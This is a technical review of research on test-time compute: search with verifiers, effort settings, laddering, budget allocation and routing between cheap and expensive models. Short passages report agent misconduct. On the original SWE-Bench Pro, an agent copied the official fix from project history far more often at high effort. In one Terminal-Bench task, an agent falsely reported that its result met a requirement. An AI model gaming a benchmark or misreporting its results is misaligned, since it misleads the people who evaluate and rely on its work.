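The researchers sorted the MATH500 problems into five equal groups by the model's own success rate, so the easiest groups are easy only relative to the rest. The verifier scored each step of a solution. To train it, the researchers had the model complete solutions from many intermediate steps and recorded how often the final answer was correct.

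They compared three ways of using the scores:

- In best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions. The researchers add up the scores of all solutions that share an answer, and the answer with the highest total wins.
- In beam search, the model writes N possible first steps. In the main version, the verifier keeps the best quarter, the model writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.
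- Lookahead search also has the model write a few steps further before the verifier scores each candidate, which costs more.

Beam search did better than best-of-N with a small budget but often worse with a large one, and lookahead search generally did worst for the amount of compute it used. On the two easiest groups of questions, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew from 4 to 256 solutions, while best-of-N did not. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

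The loss on easy questions comes from errors in the verifier. A thorough search is good at finding solutions that score well, including some that are wrong. Snell and colleagues found solutions that ended in repetitive, empty steps and others only one or two steps long. When most candidates are already right, the search can improve little, and the verifier's occasional errors matter more.

The researchers also trained the model to revise its answers, using examples with up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. No example showed a right answer being left unchanged, and in use the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. They therefore used a vote or a verifier to choose the final answer from the whole series of revisions.

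With 128 answers per question, accuracy on easier questions was highest when each answer revised the ones before it. On harder questions, it was highest with a mixture of revisions and answers written from scratch. The selection step could choose an earlier answer, so this result does not show that long reasoning is harmless on easy questions.

Choosing the best method for each difficulty group reduced compute by up to three quarters. With search, 16 solutions did nearly as well as best-of-N with 64. With revision, 64 answers did better than 256 independent ones.

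### The exchange rate with a larger model

Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with a model about 14 times its size that answered once. To make the comparison fair, they counted the compute for training as well as for answering. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, three times as many as generating one.

Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on P tokens and would generate Q tokens over its lifetime. Its total compute is 6NP + 2NQ. A model with M times the parameters and the same training data needs M times as much. If the small model instead generates k times as many tokens, the totals are equal when

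6NP + 2NkQ = M × (6NP + 2NQ)

Subtracting 6NP from both sides and dividing by 2NQ gives

k = M + 3D(M − 1), where D = P / Q

D is the ratio of training tokens to generated tokens. The less a developer expects to use the model, the larger D is, and the more extra thinking the small model can do for the same total. For M = 14, the allowances are:

| Training tokens per generated token (D) | Tokens allowed, as a multiple of normal use (k) |
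|---|---|
| 6.25 | 258 |
| 1.27 | 63 |
| 1 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.045 | 16 |
| 0 | 14 |

The study used the ratios 6.25, 1.27 and 0.045. With the largest allowance, the small model generally did better on easy and intermediate questions. With the smallest allowance, it still did better on easy questions, but the larger model was better on hard ones.

This calculation is for a developer who has not yet trained either model. A user choosing between two finished models cannot recover the training compute of either one, so that compute should not affect the choice. For that user, the term with D drops out and k is 14, which makes the allowance of 258 18 times too large.

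The comparison also doesn't count the attempts used to sort questions by difficulty or the computation the verifier uses to score solutions. The larger model answered only once, although its answer could also have been chosen by a vote over several attempts.

### One billion parameters against 405 billion

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 72.2% on MATH500, using 512 attempts per problem and a verifier. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 71.4% with one attempt. The large model did better on AIME 2024, where it solved seven problems (23.3%) and the small model solved three (10.0%).

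The small model leads by four problems out of 500 on MATH500, but it did not save compute. If the answers are equally long, its 512 attempts take 512 / 405, or about 1.3 times the compute of one answer from the large model. The verifier adds more, and reading every attempt with the largest one in the study, which has 72 billion parameters, would bring the total to about 90 times that of the large model's answer.

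Most of the small model's gain depends on the verifier. With a smaller budget than 512 attempts, the results on MATH500 were:

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Best method with a verifier | Share of errors removed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 49% |

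Liu, Gao and colleagues conclude that extra compute helps weak models most. This is true in percentage points, since the smallest model gained 40 and the largest gained 8. But the method removed roughly half of each model's errors, so most of the difference in gains comes from how many errors each model made to begin with.

A poor verifier can be worse than none. With two of the verifier families tested, search by an 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse than a plain majority vote. These verifiers had been trained on other models' solutions, and their scores did not carry over well to Llama's. A larger verifier also helped the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which reached 91.0% with a verifier ten times its size and 88.0% with one its own size.

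The study also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs beat R1 on AIME 2024, 83.3% to 79.8%, with a fifth of the inference compute. But the compute figures appear to be based on all of R1's parameters, not just those active for each token. If only active parameters are counted, the small model used nearly four times as much compute as R1.

### When the check lets wrong answers through

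In programming, a program can check each attempt by running tests, and the model can keep trying until an attempt passes. Suppose that on each attempt the model writes a right program that passes with probability c, and a wrong one that also passes with probability w. However many attempts it makes, the final accuracy is at most

c / (c + w)

If c is 30% and w is 10%, accuracy can't exceed 75%, so a larger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt is still more accurate. On an easy question with c at 97% and w at 1%, the limit is 99%, and the small model needs only 1.02 attempts on average. A good check limits wasted compute on easy questions because the process nearly always stops after one attempt.

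Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much repeated attempts help weaker models on two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked them with a much more thorough set. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the original tests. Some of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts.

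Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when compute was free, and sometimes zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

Many questions have no tests to run, so the model has to judge its own answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven ways of using extra tokens against majority voting at equal token counts. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH500. No method was reliably better than voting in any of 36 comparisons, and ten were reliably worse. Only two of those ten remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but voting scored higher in all 18 comparisons where the model inspected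 its own work.

The clearest test compared two ways of choosing from the same eight answers: voting, which takes the most common answer, and letting the model pick the best one. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting won by 8.0 points on one test set and 11.3 on the other. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap fell to 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. Rewriting an answer after criticism was worse than voting at every size. Larger models may judge their own answers better, but Mirzaei did not test any.

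### Memory, waiting time and money

*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that counting FLOPs makes small models look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out memory access. For every new token, a chip has to fetch the stored results for all the tokens before it, and small models store a lot for their size. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters takes up 1.2 gigabytes, but needs another 3.5 gigabytes to store the results for 32,000 tokens. The version with 32 billion parameters is 53 times as large, but its stored results for the same text take up 8 gigabytes, only 2.3 times as much.

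For a short question and A attempts of L tokens each, their measure of cost is approximately

cost ≈ 2 × N × A × L + (r + I) × S × A × L²

Here N is the number of parameters, S is the amount stored per token, I is the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to fetch one unit of data, and r depends on the model's design. The second term grows with the square of the length, so it is one sixteenth as large for sixteen attempts of 1,000 tokens as for a single chain of 16,000.

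By this measure, for Qwen3 models with fewer than about 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model helped more than longer reasoning or more attempts. Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models benefited from reasoning chains of more than 10,000 tokens. For models trained on R1's outputs, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. The tests used long reasoning chains on contest mathematics and programming problems, and the results for repeated attempts assumed a perfect verifier. The threshold may not hold for short answers to easy questions, where the squared term is much smaller.

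Running a model on more chips does not always make it faster. Zhao, Lv and colleagues found in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) that spreading a 14-billion-parameter model over four chips made it only 1.7 times as fast, and that a 1.5-billion-parameter model became slower. Separate attempts can run on separate chips without this loss, which gives small models an advantage when speed matters.

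In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama with four attempts came within four points of GPT-4o mini, at 43% lower cost and 41% lower latency. Sixteen attempts did worse than eight and cost twice as much. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that among models that also read images, small ones gained the most from extra compute and sometimes overtook larger ones. But extra compute lowered accuracy on tests of perception alone, where there is little to reason about.

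For someone choosing between current models, the most direct comparison is in dollars. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five low-cost models extra attempts and compared them with one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. They counted the cost of every call, including those that chose among the answers. The strongest of the five was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose output tokens cost about a seventeenth as much as Opus's. The table gives accuracy and average cost per problem.

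| Method | Mathematics (60 problems) | Programming (100 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, one attempt | 95.0%, 10.3 cents | 93.0%, 2.8 cents |
| Flash, one attempt | 76.7%, 5.1 cents | 99.0%, 1.3 cents |
| Flash, two attempts | 78.3%, 9.8 cents | 99.0%, 2.7 cents |
| Flash, three attempts, then Flash picks one | 86.7%, 17.6 cents | 96.0%, 7.7 cents |

The programming problems were easy for Flash. A second attempt doubled the cost without changing the score, and making three attempts and choosing one cost six times as much and solved three fewer problems. On mathematics, three attempts did help Flash, at $1.25 for each additional right answer, but moving to Opus cost only about 28 cents for each. These figures use DeepSeek's peak prices. At off-peak prices, which are about half as high, three attempts would cost less than Opus but would still be eight points less accurate.

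Flash was much further behind on longer tasks. On 160 tasks that involved operating apps, Flash completed 48.7% and Opus completed 92.5%. Flash completed 51.2% when it drafted two plans and followed the better one. Extra attempts are also less useful in app tasks because a wrong action may not be reversible.

How the system picked an answer mattered as much as the number of attempts. When the model chose among three programs, 376 of the 500 submissions across the five models were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most of the problem's public examples raised the total to 453 with the same candidates, at lower cost. In many of the failures under the first method, the model returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have brought that method's total to 437.

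### Dividing a fixed budget among questions

A service with a fixed budget also has to decide which questions get extra attempts. The general rule is to use each additional unit of compute where it raises expected accuracy the most. The table applies this rule to majority votes on questions with two possible answers, and shows how many points of accuracy each extra pair of attempts adds.

| Attempts | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 40% of the time |
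|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | +7.2 | +8.4 | −4.8 |
| From 3 to 5 | +1.9 | +5.3 | −3.5 |
| From 5 to 7 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −2.8 |
| From 7 to 9 | +0.2 | +2.7 | −2.3 |
| From 9 to 11 | +0.1 | +2.1 | −2.0 |

Suppose there is one question of each kind and a budget of nine attempts. Giving each question three attempts yields an average accuracy of 70.3%. If each question instead starts with one attempt, the three pairs of extra attempts that raise accuracy most are the first two pairs for the middle question and the first pair for the easy one. The easy question then gets three attempts, the middle question five and the hard question one, which raises the average to 73.6%. With a larger budget, the middle question should get eleven attempts before the easy one gets a fifth attempt.

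Taking the best next step works here because each gain is smaller than the one before. It can fail for a chain of reasoning, where the first 1,000 tokens may add nothing and the next 1,000 may complete the solution. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this problem by comparing whole budgets. They set a price λ on compute and give each question the budget b that maximises

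accuracy(b) − λ × cost(b)

The penalty per attempt is the same for every question. As it rises, the total number of attempts falls or stays the same, so a simple search can find the penalty that fits the budget. In the example above, a penalty of two points per attempt produces the same split of three, five and one.

Nobody knows the accuracy curve of a new question. Zhai, Li and colleagues collected 48 answers to each of 200 MATH problems and 200 GSM8K problems, and worked out the best number of attempts, from 1 to 16, for each problem. They trained a small classifier to predict that number from features such as question length and the uncertainty of one quick model call.

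The best allocation gave one attempt each to easy problems and to problems the model could hardly ever solve, and gave most of the extra attempts to the problems in between. The table shows DeepSeek-V3's results on MATH with an average budget of three attempts.

| Allocation | Accuracy | Average attempts used |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts for every problem | 51.7% | 2.00 |
| Random | 53.4% | 2.98 |
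| Classifier | 57.5% | 2.73 |
| Best possible, with known accuracy curves | 58.6% | 3.02 |

The paper highlights the classifier's 5.8-point gain over an equal budget for every question. That baseline is weak, because the permitted numbers of attempts did not include three, and a vote between two answers can only be unanimous or tied. Random allocation is a fairer comparison, and the classifier beat it by 4.1 points. On GSM8K, where one attempt was right 94.6% of the time, the classifier reached 96.5% accuracy with an average of 1.68 attempts.

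These results probably overstate how well the classifier would do on new questions. Holding back a fifth of 200 problems leaves 40 for testing, and average accuracy on 40 problems should vary by several points from one random selection to the next. The reported variation is only about 0.1 points, so the scores may include problems the classifier was trained on. In a separate test on pooled data, the classifier chose the best number of attempts 82% of the time, compared with at least 91% in the main results.

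## One model at every effort setting

The examples above used the extra compute to make more attempts at a question. Most people who use current models get one attempt and choose an effort setting for it. They have to choose before they know how hard the question is, and many accept the default.

### What the settings do

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their levels in guides for developers.

| Level | Claude models | OpenAI models |
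|---|---|---|
| None | Not a level, though some models let developers turn thinking off | No reasoning; for voice, quick look-ups and classification |
| Low | Skips thinking for simple tasks | Light reasoning, for uses such as drafting and customer support |
| Medium | May skip thinking for simple queries; default on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Default on most models whose default the guide gives |
| High | Thinks on most requests that benefit; default on all other Claude models with effort settings | Hard reasoning and complex debugging |
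| Extra high | Thinks more readily and deeply than at high | Long runs, if tests show a clear benefit |
| Max | No limit on the length of thinking | The most complex tasks |

A high effort setting does not force a model to think for long. Anthropic writes that Claude decides for each request whether to think, and that no effort level guarantees that it will. According to OpenAI, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, do not let users turn reasoning off.

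Anthropic's *Effort* calls the effort setting a "behavioral signal", not a strict token budget. The setting also affects how often a model uses tools, so a low level reduces tool calls as well as thinking tokens. In ChatGPT, the equivalent control is a slider that runs from Instant to Pro. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers every position except Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, so moving to Pro changes the model as well as the effort.

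Anthropic advises in one guide that the max effort level of Claude Opus 4.7 costs much more for a small gain on most work, and that it can cause overthinking on some tasks that need little intelligence. Its guide for users of its apps describes harmful overthinking, in which the model may reach a correct answer, keep verifying and "talk itself out of it". Neither guide includes measurements of how often this happens.

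In *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, Willison gave four OpenAI models the same drawing prompt at every effort level. GPT-6 Astra used 1,906 output tokens at low and 12,638 at max, which raised the price from about 10 cents to 63 cents. Token use rose unevenly between levels. GPT-5.6 Terra used almost the same number of tokens at low and medium, though each figure comes from a single run.

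### Eight models on the same tasks

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough comparison of effort settings so far. It likens reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot tell even afterwards how much of it was necessary. Someone who gets a right answer at high effort does not learn whether low effort would have been enough.

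The researchers therefore ran the same tasks at each setting. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna, from strongest to weakest), Claude Sonnet 5 and four open models: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two of the four tests, AIME 2026 and GPQA, require a single answer to each question. The models made ten attempts at each of 30 AIME problems and four at each of 198 GPQA questions. The other two tests use agents, which are models that work through a task in many calls, running commands and reading the results. The agents did Terminal-Bench's 89 command-line tasks and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which require changes to real software. Each agent did each task only once per setting because of the cost.

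| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, AIME | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Sol, AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Luna, GPQA | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Sol, GPQA | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |

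On AIME, raising effort from low to extra high improved Luna's score by 21 points but Sol's by only three, because the problems were already easy for Sol at low effort.

### Paying more for tasks already solved

To isolate the cost of effort, Sun, Kwon and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. On Terminal-Bench, raising effort from low to extra high multiplied the cost by 2.5 for Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

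This comparison can show how much extra compute higher effort uses, but not whether it makes answers worse. For the agents, a task counts only if the single run at each setting succeeded, so accuracy is always 100%. Any task that failed because of higher effort would have been excluded.

On AIME and GPQA, the set also includes questions that were not easy. A problem counts as solved at a setting if any attempt is right, so the set can include one that Luna solved once in ten attempts at low effort and every time at extra high. In that case, the extra spending made a correct answer more likely.

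Thinking tokens account for only part of the increase. For Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the charge for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task, which is nearly half of the total increase. At extra high, Sol made 28.4 calls per task, compared with 14.7 at low, and each call processes the whole history of the task again. If every call adds a similar amount of text, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls:

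total input ≈ (text added per call) × (number of calls)² / 2

Sol made 1.93 times as many calls, and 1.93² is 3.7, close to the actual 3.5-fold rise in the input charge.

The same effect can make it expensive to turn reasoning off. On tasks Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort. Turning reasoning off saved thinking tokens but raised the input charge from about 0.2 cents to 2.6 cents, apparently because Luna needed many more small steps to reach the same result. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), another test of agents that use tools, reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 5, which used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium.

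Routine work is a better test of whether high effort harms easy tasks, provided that researchers count every run, not only the successful ones. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested Terra and Sol on 14 office jobs, such as processing refunds and coding invoices, at low and max effort. Each job included one item that the rules required the agent to set aside, and a forbidden tool that would have completed it. In 840 runs, the agents never used the forbidden tool and completed the work correctly at both levels, so max effort had no visible harm or benefit.

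The low setting used about 43% fewer output tokens and 20% less time. The cost saving is smaller because these agents process far more input tokens than they generate as output. Terra's typical run had 22,591 input tokens at low effort and about 26,140 at max. At the list prices Willison gives, without discounts for repeated input, low effort would cut Terra's bill by about 19%.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues describe effort as behaving like a fixed multiplier on computation, and the office jobs fit that description. Terra wrote 72 reasoning tokens per run at low effort and 408 at max, nearly six times as many. But 408 tokens over 17 calls is only 24 per call, so the model did adjust to the easy work and wasted few tokens even at max.

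### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model can solve more tasks in total at a higher effort setting and still fail some that it solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

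These losses are weak evidence that more effort does harm, since a second run at the same setting would lose some tasks too. Suppose Sol has an 80% chance of solving each of 41 tasks at either setting, and its results on the other tasks never change. On average, it would lose between six and seven tasks between runs and gain as many others. If each of Sol's 13 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would happen 58% of the time.

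To check how much chance matters, the researchers analysed published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if the lower setting solved it at least once and the higher setting failed all four times. All five models still had losses at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and extra high. But a task that a model solves a quarter of the time has a 22% chance of being counted as lost even if effort makes no difference. The researchers conclude that the losses occur "at rates comparable to chance" and do not treat them as a systematic decline. The abstract's claim that higher effort "frequently fails" on tasks that lower effort solved suggests more harm than this evidence supports.

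Extra effort can also cause failures when time, steps or money are limited. On SWE-Bench Pro, a correct solution that costs more than $5 counts as a failure. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, allows 20 steps per task. Raising effort from low to high improved five of ten models and left four unchanged, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It used up its steps on repetitive reasoning and reached the limit in 92% of its failures.

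### How agents use the extra effort

More effort also changes the way an agent works. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro included the history of each software project, and that history sometimes contained the official fix. Sol looked up the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra high. The researchers therefore built a corrected version, which removes the history and blocks most internet access. Part of the apparent benefit of effort disappeared:

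| Model | Original: low → highest setting | Corrected: low → highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
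| GLM-5.2 (high → max) | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |

The average gain fell from 26 points to 8. Each of the 44 tasks is worth 2.3 points, so the results for single models are rough. The rise in Sol's cost from $0.27 to $1.24 comes from the original version, where some of the extra work went into finding and copying the official fix. In the corrected version, higher effort also cost more, 1.8 to 25.6 times as much on tasks that a model always solved.

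Agents also check their work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. More checking does not help if the agent checks the wrong thing. In one task, Sol passed at low effort, but at its highest setting it reported that its result met a numerical requirement when the result failed the grading program's check.

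Some of what agents write can be removed without affecting the result. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a second model mark repetition and padding in Kimi K3's work, and deleted the marked text while the agent was running. This removed 41–46% of the reasoning and largely preserved performance on two tests. However, when they deleted the marked text after the first turn on one of those tests and let the agent continue, success fell from 75.3% to 65.6%. Text that looks redundant to the second model may still be useful to the agent early in a task.

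### Low effort first

A service can try each task at low effort first and move up only if the answer fails a check, an approach called laddering. Sun, Kwon and colleagues test a two-step version that starts at the lowest reasoning level and, if that answer fails, makes a fresh attempt at the highest.

Let L be the average cost of a low-effort attempt, H the cost of a high-effort one, and f the share of tasks that low effort fails. Laddering pays for low effort every time and for high effort only after a failure:

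cost of laddering = L + f × H

It is cheaper than always using high effort if L + f × H < H, which means

f < 1 − L / H

Laddering runs each task at low effort first, then reruns the failures at high effort. Compared with running every task at high effort, it saves a fraction 1 − f − L/H of the cost, where f is the share of tasks that fail at low effort, and L and H are the average costs per task at low and high effort. If low effort costs a quarter as much as high effort, laddering saves money as long as fewer than 75% of tasks fail at low effort.

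| Low-effort cost as a share of high | Low effort fails 5% | Fails 20% | Fails 50% | Fails 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% saved | 70% saved | 40% saved | 10% saved |
| 25% | 70% saved | 55% saved | 25% saved | 5% extra |
| 50% | 45% saved | 30% saved | No change | 30% extra |
| 80% | 15% saved | No change | 30% extra | 60% extra |

Laddering works best on easy questions. If low effort fails on 3% of them, laddering saves money as long as low effort costs less than 97% as much as high effort.

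The formula assumes that high effort costs the same on every task. In practice, the tasks that low effort fails tend to be the expensive ones, and laddering still pays for those at high effort. It avoids high effort only on the tasks that low effort solves. The more exact condition is

L < (1 − f) × (average cost of high effort on the tasks that low effort solves)

For Sol on Terminal-Bench, the simple formula predicts a saving of 37%, but the actual saving was 17.4%. The formula uses the 23.6% of tasks that low effort failed and its cost on the tasks that Sol always solved, which was about 40% of the cost at extra high.

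Across the eight models, laddering saved a median of 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro compared with always using the highest setting. On Terminal-Bench, four models saved money and four cost more, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cost 88% more. Its retries cannot have cost more than running every task at max, so its low-effort attempts must have cost at least 88% as much as max.

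Counting the user's waiting time makes laddering look better. Sun, Kwon and colleagues valued this time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. For Terra on Terminal-Bench, this raised the saving from 4.8% to 19.5%. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the model writes.

### A reliable check and a second attempt

Laddering also matched or beat the highest setting's accuracy for every model and test, but the method guarantees this. The researchers combined existing results instead of running a new experiment, and used the tests' own grading to decide when to retry. A task therefore counted as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort attempt succeeded, so laddering could not solve fewer tasks than high effort alone.

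A user with a new question has no answer key, so the check used in laddering may miss wrong answers. Suppose low effort is right 90% of the time, and high effort keeps all of those answers and corrects half of the rest, for an accuracy of 95%. With a perfect check, laddering also reaches 95%. If the check misses 40% of the wrong answers, laddering corrects only 60% of the answers high effort would have corrected, and its accuracy falls to 93%.

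A check can also reject good work and trigger a retry that wastes compute. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 seemed to complete 29 of 31 operations. The two failures were caused by mistakes in the checking program, and after the researchers fixed it, all five effort levels scored 31. Scores on another task were also the same at every level. The paper warns that such results are weak evidence about whether effort improves accuracy, since the scores had no room to improve.

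Laddering also allows a second attempt at each failed task, while a single high-effort run does not. To separate the two effects, Sun, Kwon and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to compare three policies, each with up to two attempts. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
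| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

For every model, two attempts at the highest setting solved more tasks than laddering. Part of laddering's lead over a single attempt must therefore come from the retry rather than from starting at low effort. Starting at low effort lowers the price. For Sol, laddering cost 37% less than two attempts at the highest setting, and its solve rate was three points lower. For Luna, which almost never succeeds at low effort on these tasks, laddering cost 28% less, and its solve rate was more than 13 points lower.

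### Choosing the level in advance

If a model could tell how much effort a task needs, it could skip the failed first attempt. Sun, Kwon and colleagues gave each model the task description, warned it that thinking longer on an easy task "buys nothing", and asked it to choose the lowest effort level at which it expected to succeed. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3's choices and random ones both gave a success rate of 79.5%, though Kimi K3's choices cost 3.1% less.

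The researchers tried only one way of asking. A model may have more information about difficulty than it expresses when asked, as Lugoloobi and Russell's readouts of internal activity suggest. An agent may also discover how difficult a task is only after starting it, for example when a command fails. However, Anthropic notes that changing the main effort setting during a conversation can invalidate the stored results for earlier text, though some models now allow a change for a single message without that loss.

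### How much identical requests can differ

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) shows why small differences between settings should be interpreted cautiously. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. Setting effort to high cost about one cent (15%) more per call, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Accuracy was 92.7% with the setting and 91.3% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

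However, high is the default on Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's documentation states that setting it explicitly has the same effect as leaving it out. The experiment therefore does not compare high effort with less effort. The request with the explicit setting also went first in every pair, so conditions on the service may have affected the two groups differently. The median call cost 4.2 cents with the setting and 4.1 cents without it, and the gap in the averages came from expensive calls. If the documentation is right, two groups of 150 equivalent calls can differ in average cost by 15%.

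The cost of single calls varied much more. On one competition problem, with effort set to high, Sonnet 5's attempts cost between 0.06 cents and 39 cents. The most expensive attempt was right. The cheapest was wrong, which shows underthinking at high effort on a problem the model could sometimes solve. Without the effort setting, all five attempts cost 0.06 cents and were wrong.

### Does more effort help agents overall?

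The best-known evidence against high effort comes from an earlier study of agents, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It compared two effort levels in four models on tests of programming, science, web browsing and customer service. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and test. The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs overstates this result, because the 21 include ties.

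The count is also close to what chance would produce. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, at least 21 of 36 comparisons would favour the lower setting about a fifth of the time, and ties make such a count more likely. The models are now old, and "high" meant only 4,096 thinking tokens for the three Claude models. The result is better evidence that modest extra thinking had little consistent effect on those agents than that it harmed them.

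Newer tests more often find a benefit on demanding work. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points compared with the default. The sixth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, lost 3.7 points. On tasks that required it to notice a problem nobody had assigned, it wrote 26% more at high effort but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It read less of the shared workspace, where the problem was, and passed 27% of the runs instead of 52%. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on work in a simulated organisation, found that more effort helped Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also found that the higher setting raised the cost of a Claude Fable 5.2 run from $1.05 to $7.54.

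Providers can change how much a model thinks without renaming its effort settings. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026) uses data from the author's own service, which has pairs of models do the same real programming task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol wrote far fewer reasoning tokens than their opponents, while their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had been close to normal. micjm calls the new models "underthinking outliers". The data come from only one author's service, and token counts cannot show whether the missing reasoning was useful. On easy questions, the same change could mean less waste.

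## Choosing between cheap and expensive models for each question

An effort setting changes how much compute one model uses on a question. A service with several models can also use a router to send each question to a cheap model or an expensive one.

### The routing rule

A router should use the large model when

(large model's accuracy − small model's accuracy) × V > large model's cost − small model's cost

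Accuracy here means the chance of answering this particular question correctly. V is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, in the same units as the costs.

Suppose 80% of a service's questions are easy and 20% are hard. The small model gets 95% of the easy questions right and the large model 97%. On the hard questions, the small model gets 30% right and the large model 70%. An answer costs 1 unit from the small model and 10 from the large one. On a hard question, the large model adds 40 points of accuracy for 9 extra units, which is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than 22.5 units. On an easy question, the same 9 units add only 2 points, so a correct answer has to be worth more than 450 units.

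The last column of the table is the average value of an answer minus its cost, with V set at 100.

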